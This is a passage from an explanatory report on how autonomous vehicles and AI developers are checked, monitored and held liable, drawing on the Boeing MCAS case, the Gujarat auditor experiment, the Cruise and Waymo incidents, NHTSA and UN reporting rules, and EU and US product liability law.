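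One new item was flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees in one activation. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not send the FAA updated certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

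False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Boeing's checkers had excellent access and skill, but they weren't very independent. A House committee's investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), described a November 2016 company survey of the people working for the FAA inside Boeing. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that many of them felt they also had to please Boeing, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the mistakes over MCAS.

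Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of the manufacturer's representatives. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions on certain critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Supervisors who interfere with a representative face civil penalties.

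An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work and reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs in a downturn. A law can forbid such pressure, but removing the reasons for it is harder while the company pays the people who check its work.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

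Changing how checkers are paid can make a large difference. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

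Researchers randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep the usual system (240 plants) or to follow new rules (233 plants). Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

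The second result matters more because it shows that honest audits changed what the factories did. But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only central payment might get much less benefit.

Inspecting plants more often is different from auditing them better. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a separate trial in Gujarat in which the same four researchers doubled how often the regulator inspected plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose itself, which suggests that inspectors with local knowledge should keep some freedom to decide where to look.

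Safety cases are harder to audit than pollution readings. An engineer can repeat a reading with another instrument, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a list of hazards is sufficient. A regulator could still adapt the practice of repeat checks by having a second team review a random sample of safety cases.

### Private regulators under licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

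Private regulators could help where technology changes faster than officials can write rules. A private regulator can pay engineers more than a government agency can, and it can drop a useless test without waiting for a new law. But it also needs to keep developers as customers, and a developer in a hurry might prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's threat to withdraw regulators' licences to prevent such leniency.

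The threat of withdrawing a private regulator's licence works only if the government can recognise a bad regulator. Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers, and the government tolerates one serious accident per developer every 50 years. A competent regulator would average one accident during a five-year licence, and one half as effective would average two. If the government withdrew licences after two accidents, it would punish the competent regulator 26% of the time and spare the poor one 41% of the time. For rare disasters, the government would have to examine regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires some of the expertise it hoped they would provide.

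How regulators are paid matters here too. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models such a market. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because developers adapted to how hard the regulators were looking. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward if they miss something they should have found. The result is theoretical, but it fits the repeat checks in Gujarat.

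### Audit laws for AI developers

State legislators have begun to apply these ideas to companies that develop AI models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, such as running the tests it promised before each release. It is less likely to stop a dangerous release, because a company could launch a model a month after one audit and replace it before the next.

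California's SB 813 is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. In its early 2025 versions, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection gives developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the plan depends on the Attorney General noticing when a certifier becomes lax.

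AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way for people to report their misconduct, and rules against conflicts of interest. A register would help the state exclude dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't by itself require any developer to hire an honest one. Neither California bill became law in 2025.

AI companies have also started to let outside evaluators work on their premises. This gives the evaluators better access, but the company still decides what happens when one of them objects.

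### What a real check needs, and what it costs

An assessor has to choose some of the tests. If the developer of a driverless taxi selects the test dummies, the road and the time of night, the assessor learns only how the taxi performs in conditions the developer has already considered. The assessor also needs the raw results, including failed tests, and the right to talk to engineers without their managers present. This access must continue until release because the design can change after the assessor has reviewed it. In the case of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's certification engineers had documents that were correct only for an earlier design.

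The developer should not choose its assessor, even if it pays for the assessment. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign assessors from a list, much as Duflo and colleagues did. Some assessors will know less about a system than the one its developer would have picked, so they need time to learn about it. Their objections must also have consequences. At a minimum, the developer should have to answer each objection in writing and send the objection and the answer to someone who can delay the launch.

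The direct cost of the review is modest for a large fleet. Six assessors working for ten weeks would spend 2,400 hours. NHTSA's estimate for a voluntary self-assessment implies a labour cost of about $118 an hour. At that rate, the review would cost roughly $280,000, or $140 for each of the 2,000 hypothetical taxis. Scarce specialists might charge three times as much. A small company with 20 delivery robots would find either price much harder to pay, which is a reason to match the depth of the review to the risk.

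Delaying deployment for an assessment can affect casualties as well as costs. If the hypothetical taxis would cause 70 casualties a year where average drivers cause 100, keeping them off the road for ten weeks would mean about six extra casualties. If a hidden fault meant that they would cause 130, the same delay would prevent about six, and correcting the fault would prevent many more. Developers can shorten the delay by involving assessors during design, as long as the assessors don't help design the system they will later judge.

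Software updates put the most strain on outside checks. Suppose ten developers each release a new version every month. Full reviews of all 120 versions, at 2,400 hours each, would take 288,000 hours a year, or the work of about 160 people. If each developer had one full review a year and 240-hour reviews of its remaining updates, 28 people could do it. The shorter reviews would miss some faults, particularly in learned systems. The regulator could reduce this risk by picking a few updates at random for full review, without telling developers in advance which ones.

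## Monitoring, incident reporting and changes after deployment

An outside review covers a system at one moment. Once the taxi is carrying passengers, it meets situations that neither its developer nor its assessor considered, and the developer keeps changing the software. Assurance therefore has to continue as a cycle, and any step in it can fail. The taxi detects that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), falls back to a safe state and records the event. The operator investigates the event and reports it to the regulator. A fix, recall or restriction follows, and engineers revise the safety case.

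### Detecting trouble and falling back

Suppose the fictional taxi's ODD excludes thick fog. A runtime monitor, software that checks conditions while the taxi drives, might compare the lidar's range with a fixed minimum. It might also compare the taxi's position with a map of approved roads and check for sensor readings unlike anything in the detector's training data. If any check fails, the taxi begins its fallback.

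Choosing the limit means trading missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 taxis, which drives 100 million miles a year, meets thick fog once every 50,000 miles. A monitor that recognises fog 95% of the time would catch 1,900 cases a year and miss 100. If it also raised a false alarm every 1,000 miles, it would cause 100,000 needless stops a year, any of which could block a road or surprise the driver behind. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer of these stops but miss more fog.

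AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the UN rules distinguish systems that ask a person to take over from those that must manage alone. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the UN guidance under which the vehicle should end fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal doesn't specify how the vehicle should get there, because the best way depends on the situation. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves the vehicle in traffic, while pulling over takes longer and requires working sensors.

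According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the UN text requires a report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. A taxi whose fallback stopped it on a level crossing might therefore trigger no report under that requirement.

### Recording the event and telling the regulator

The UN rules require a data recorder so that investigators can find out what the system detected and did. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record: time-stamped events, such as leaving the ODD or starting a fallback, and continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. Sidley adds that the draft rules require protection against tampering, standard formats and help from the manufacturer in interpreting the data.

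In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies that make or operate automated driving systems, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. The table compares it with the UN duties, as described in a summary on Mondaq by the law firm Bennett Jones.

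| Duty | UN rules | NHTSA's order, for driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent report | Promptly after a critical event | Within five days of learning of a serious crash |
| Follow-up | Within 30 days, where required | By the 15th of the next month, if important facts change |
| Routine data | Annual safety-performance data | Monthly reports of less serious crashes |
| Events other than crashes | Include leaving the ODD, emergency manoeuvres and cybersecurity incidents | None |

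A crash is serious under the American order if someone dies or goes to hospital, any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. The five days start when the company receives notice from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the claim. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

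The 2025 changes relaxed earlier duties. Companies previously had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update ten days later. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance car merely because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA also set a $1,000 damage threshold for the monthly reports on driverless vehicles.

The UN rules cover more kinds of event, but manufacturers need to know which ones count. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would include a decline in driving performance beyond expected variation, which ageing sensors might cause. According to the document, UN delegates may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

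### How the threshold changes the figures

A company must still report a crash below the $1,000 threshold if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The crashes left out of the data are mostly minor bumps in which someone else ran into the driverless car. They may include some in which a passenger got a sore neck but didn't go to hospital.

For example, suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year. In 40, one of its taxis struck something or crashed alone, and in the other 60, another vehicle struck the taxi. If 25 of those 60 were minor, the company would report 100 crashes under the old order but 75 under the new one. The reported total would fall by a quarter, and the share in which the taxi struck something or crashed alone would rise from 40% to 53%, even though the driving had not changed. Anyone comparing crash totals from before and after June 2025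 first has to remove these minor crashes from the earlier figures.

Crash counts also depend on how recently the system must have been on. NHTSA counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla uses five seconds in its own statistics for its supervised driving system. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before the car hits it, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. The length of the window makes little difference for a taxi with no driver to take over.

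The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Without these, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a crash exposed a weakness in the driving or in the monitor that should have stopped the taxi.

The largest omission from NHTSA's order is any event without a collision, though the order does cover a driverless car that contributes to someone else's crash without touching anything. By contrast, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) treats a military drone's departure from its assigned area as reportable, along with near collisions and any unplanned in-flight use of the system that ends a flight in an emergency. These reports let officials learn from fallbacks that worked as well as those that failed.

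### Cruise's incomplete account

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved both a dangerous fallback and a failure to report it. After the taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after such a collision, so it dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. Pulling over is sensible when nobody is under the vehicle, so a safety case that relied on it needed evidence that the taxi could detect a person there.

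Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to show them a video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings planned to let officials see the dragging in the video and did not mention it aloud, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's DMV said it learned of the manoeuvre from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

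Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and "us versus them" attitude to officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason for caution. The regulators' complaint doesn't depend on the company's motive, because they couldn't assess a danger that nobody had described to them.

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
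|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and additional reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

In November 2023, Cruise also recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

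The penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024. GM cited cost and competition, so the crash was probably only one of the reasons. Still, a company deciding what to tell a regulator has more to fear from a suspension than from fines of this size.

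### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The next month, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles.

Much of the later evidence came from Austin, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally. By late November, the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road. Five happened in November, after Waymo had changed its software to deal with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo declined.

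In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. An American manufacturer must recall a vehicle with a safety defect even if it can fix the defect with a wireless update. Waymo said the whole fleet had the corrected software by 17 November, but Austin's cameras recorded further violations in December and January. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

The NTSB's preliminary findings on one January case point to a different weakness, in the exchange between the taxi and a remote assistance worker. The taxi sent the worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on, the worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Better bus detection would not fix this if a worker's wrong answer could still override it. The safety case would need a claim about the whole exchange, including what the worker can see and how the taxi should act on a doubtful answer.

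The Austin violations involved no collisions or reported injuries, so NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed them. The district caught them on cameras it had installed to watch human drivers. The recordings don't give a violation rate, because nobody published how often Waymo taxis waited correctly for a stopped bus. Even without a rate, repeated violations after a fix are good evidence that the fix was inadequate. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) still listed the bus violations among the problems behind NHTSA's plan for driving-behaviour standards.

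### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

San Francisco's firefighters noticed another hazard, driverless cars getting in their way, before it appeared in any crash statistics. The fire department kept its own log of these incidents and by August 2023 had recorded more than 50 that year. A taxi that stops in front of a fire station may not hit anything, and it may be doing what its fallback software was designed to do.

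On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA described this as a "functional insufficiency", the kind of design weakness that ISO 21448 addresses. It called on developers to fix the problem and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

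The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, so it establishes a hazard without showing how common it is or who manages it best. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says that the details point towards Waymo, but Waymo has the largest fleet and would probably cause the most incidents even if its vehicles behaved no worse than others. Human drivers obstruct ambulances too, but they can usually move when a firefighter shouts. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, NHTSA's administrator, Morrison, said that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to drive a vehicle away.

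California has since turned much of this into law. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) sets out duties that have applied since 1 July 2026. A remote worker must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and each vehicle needs a two-way voice device. When officials send a message marking off an emergency area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, keeps these duties and adds more from July 2028:

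- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must send a local technician who can move or tow the vehicle after a crash, an obstruction or a request from emergency officials.
- During a fleetwide failure, they must tell local governments where their vehicles are and in what condition.
- They must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once.

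A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why remote support capacity matters. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the requests came faster than staff could answer. Stationary taxis blocked junctions. Suppose 1,000 taxis each need help after every five minutes of driving, and 70 workers take 30 seconds per request. The workers can answer 140 requests a minute, which is enough to keep only 700 taxis moving, so the other 300 would be standing still at any given time.

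The law's penalty is weaker than its duties. Cities and counties can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if the vehicle blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes. A taxi that delays an ambulance for 20 minutes would not incur this penalty, even though a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait that long. The reporting requirement may do more good. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions, immobilised vehicles and technicians' response times, and the department must publish summaries for each manufacturer. If it also publishes mileage, outsiders will be able to compare companies on a harm that crash reports omit.

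Other governments are considering similar rules. A federal bill, H.R. 10033, would require emergency guides, a hotline and a national performance standard, though it is unlikely to advance in this Congress, according to The Legal 500. Draft UN guidance from Britain, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for strategies to detect and follow instructions such as "pull over" or "move out of the way", given by lights, sirens or written signs. A manufacturer could use remote workers for this or let an official drive the vehicle.

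### Which updates need fresh approval

A developer that finds a fault needs to correct it quickly, but the correction may introduce another. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must run an audited process that tracks which software each vehicle has and checks whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one before the update goes out. A retrained pedestrian detector in the taxi would probably need this approval because the safety case relies on the detector's performance, whereas a new music player would not.

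The UN rules for automated driving assume that a vehicle does not change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road. The developer can still collect data from the fleet, retrain the software centrally and release a tested version. Retraining centrally keeps the taxis in a fleet from gradually becoming different systems, each without safety evidence of its own.

US federal law does not require approval for updates to the driving system in an ordinary car. NHTSA can act if an update creates a defect, and California requires approval before a company expands its operational design domain (ODD). A company could therefore need California's permission to add a new district, but not to replace the neural network that controls its cars in a district where they already drive.

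American medical-device law offers a compromise. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain stroke-detection software to work with a new brain scanner, provided the software still finds an agreed share of strokes in a separate set of test scans. Using the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan.

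A plan for the taxi might let its developer add images of dark clothing to the training data, as long as detection at 45 m does not get worse for any group of pedestrians. Raising the speed limit or adding a thermal camera would still need a full review. The plan would save reviewers from repeating the same work every month and let the developer correct known faults sooner.

The tests need a fixed baseline, because small losses add up. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in a test, and the plan allows each monthly update to score up to 0.2 percentage points below the previous version. After 12 updates, the detector could miss 3.4% of pedestrians instead of 1%, even though every update had passed. Comparing each version with the one the regulator approved would prevent this. The regulator should also replace some of the test images from time to time, since a developer who uses the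 same images every month can end up tuning the detector to them.

Advance approval works only for changes that someone can foresee. Cruise had not planned for a pedestrian under the car, so correcting this meant reconsidering what the taxi should do after any collision.

### Learning from use without using the public as testers

Some faults appear only in service. Developers can correct them across a fleet faster than human drivers can learn from their mistakes, because one correction reaches every vehicle. But pedestrians and schoolchildren bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Developers can reduce that risk by first running new software in the background, where it makes decisions but does not control the vehicle. This shows where the new version would act differently from the old one, but not how other road users would have reacted.

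Developers can then release the update to a small part of the fleet. Suppose the update contains a fault that injures someone once every million miles, and engineers need two weeks after the first injury to find and remove it. A fleet driving four million miles a week would injure about eight more people in those two weeks. If only 5% of the vehicles had the update, the expected number would be 0.4. The first injury would still happen, but after about five weeks on average instead of about two days. However, if the update corrects a serious known fault, the other 95% of the fleet keeps that fault until it gets the update.

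A temporary restriction can protect people while engineers investigate a fault. Waymo could have kept its taxis away from Austin's school bus routes for a few hours each school day while its engineers studied the recordings. It would have lost some fares, but the engineers could already learn plenty from the recordings they had. Waymo was wrong to refuse this restriction, because continuing to drive there exposed more children to a fault it already knew about. The UN rules give authorities a stronger option for the worst cases by requiring vehicles to support remote termination and then stay out of use until someone restores their authorisation.

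People also have to be willing to report what went wrong, and fear of lawsuits can make incident reports as guarded as safety cases. Aviation regulators try to avoid this by separating prevention from blame. For instance, *Safety Occurrence Reporting* (2024), from Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of reports, sets confidentiality rules and protects the people who file them.

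Road regulators could protect individual engineers and their preliminary analyses in the same way, while publishing the basic facts of each event: what the vehicle did, which software it was running, whether it was inside its ODD and who was hurt. That protection should not cover a company that leaves those facts out. More confidentiality would not have helped at Cruise, where employees had recorded the dragging and discussed it among themselves but the company did not tell the regulator about it.

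## Liability and insurance

Liability law determines who must pay for harm caused by an autonomous system, such as an injured pedestrian's medical bills, and insurance spreads the cost. Both can also prevent injuries. If a developer expects to pay for harm, it has a financial reason to avoid causing it, even if no official understands its software.

### How paying for harm changes the safety budget

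Suppose a taxi company spends *x* a year on safety, and *H(x)* is the harm its taxis can then be expected to cause. If the company expects to pay for a share *q* of that harm, it keeps its own costs lowest by minimising

$$x + qH(x).$$

The table shows five safety packages for a fictional fleet. Each casualty counts as £500,000 of harm, and amounts are in millions of pounds a year.

| Package | Casualties | Spending | Harm | Company's cost if it pays for all harm | Company's cost if it pays for 40% |
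|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Basic | 80 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 21 |
| Standard | 50 | 12 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| Thorough | 20 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 28 |
| Maximum | 8 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 45.6 |

A company that pays for all the harm chooses the thorough package, which also has the lowest total cost to society. A company that pays for 40% of it chooses the basic package, and 60 more people are killed or injured each year. Moving from basic to standard would cost this company £7 million and save it only £6 million in compensation, although it would prevent £15 million of harm.

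A company may pay for only part of the harm it causes because many victims never sue and others sue but can't prove the cause. Someone owed £2,000 for bruises won't risk £20,000 in legal fees. If a self-driving taxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the evidence may be in an event recorder that only the developer can read. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages in the cases that succeed. If those cases covered only 40% of the harm, courts would have to award two and a half times the harm in each one for the company to pay in full.

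Raising damages awards doesn't make a company more careful when the harm already exceeds its assets. Suppose a start-up worth £20 million has a software fault with a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing £200 million of harm across its fleet. Correcting the fault costs £1 million a year and prevents an expected £4 million of harm. But the start-up can lose only £20 million, so its own expected loss is £400,000 a year, and it leaves the fault alone. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance is one remedy, if the insurer can tell which companies have corrected the fault.

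### What an injured pedestrian must prove

Suppose the taxi with the lidar fault hits the pedestrian in the soaked black coat. What she must prove depends on the kind of claim she brings.

| Claim | What she must prove | What she doesn't have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer or operator failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | That the taxi was defective |
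| Strict product liability | The taxi was defective, and the defect caused her injury | That anyone was careless |
| Britain's insurer-pays-first scheme | An insured taxi was driving itself and caused the accident that injured her | That anyone was careless or the taxi was defective |

In a negligence case, the developer could argue that competent reviewers had accepted its assumption about reflective clothing and that it had followed the relevant standards. Courts may treat such compliance as evidence of care. If the court accepted the developer's argument, the claimant would get nothing.

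Strict liability removes that defence, but she still has to prove a defect. Many American states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a thermal camera, would have prevented the injury. She needs expert witnesses to show this, and a modest claim may not cover their fees.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first, then can claim the money back from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as the developer. The technical dispute over responsibility therefore moves from the injured person to the insurer, which has lawyers, engineers and perhaps many similar claims. The injured person's own carelessness can still reduce the payment, and causation can still be disputed. If a self-driving taxi stops suddenly in a cycle lane and a cyclist runs into it, a court may have to decide whether the taxi caused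 the accident.

The scheme compensates victims well, but its effect on developers depends on the insurer's later claim against them. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's strict liability law, doesn't clearly treat software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that it should. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. Until the law changes, an insurer may struggle to recover its money when the defect is purely in the software and nobody was careless.

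### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 strict liability rules and expressly covers software. It also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, so a robotaxi developer can't escape liability by operating its taxis instead of selling them.

The pedestrian still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That could include the lidar tests in which every dummy wore pale clothes. The court must presume that the taxi was defective if any of these conditions is met:

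- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant can show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

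Developers also remain responsible after launch. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that knew about the black coat problem and delayed the correction could be liable even if the taxi met every expectation when it entered service.

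The development risk defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It probably wouldn't help here, because engineers already know that dark cloth reflects little light. It could matter more for a neural network that fails in a way no known test would reveal.

The Directive doesn't cover negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law still governs those claims.

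### How far member states have got

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, as some law firms still do, but an official correction moved the date by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, so two taxis of the same model could fall under different laws.

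Each country must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and most were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken early steps and five with no known progress, including Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but that count seems out of date. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

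An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, the pedestrian would have to rely on its existing law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive where they can.

The national laws also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft omits the development risk defence, while Germany and several others keep it. Finland and Sweden also omit the word "excessive" when describing the difficulty a claimant must face before the court presumes a defect. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this.

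Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties too, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, though these can refuse to reveal trade secrets. At a parliamentary hearing summarised in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a consumer federation wanted victims to have a right to evidence before suing. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for one because he expected companies to hand over evidence early to discourage hopeless lawsuits. That seems plausible when the evidence helps the company, but when it doesn't, many victims won't sue because they would have to do so without knowing what the records contain.

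### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on vehicle automation involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American website Electrek.

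In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages can make up for harm that a company causes but never pays for. If that were their only purpose, the $243 million total would be right if Tesla usually paid for about 18% of the harm for which it owed compensation. Nothing suggests that the jury reasoned this way, and punitive damages are also meant to punish.

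Tesla appealed, arguing in November 2026 that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's name and promotion misled him and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Applied to Tesla's share of those compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the total to about $172 million.

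Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say the Tesla verdict could stifle new products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both sides could be right, but about different products, and one verdict can't show which effect is larger.

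*Benavides* shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a driver was plainly careless. It is a much weaker guide to liability for driverless taxis. Much of the dispute concerned what the driver, McGee, believed about Autopilot and whether the car should have kept him attentive, and neither question arises when nobody is driving. The developer of a driverless taxi also has no driver to share the blame with, though its lawyers could argue that the system drove as well as a careful person, a comparison that *Benavides* did not settle.

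Under the EU Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to victims doesn't shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. A manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe them full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

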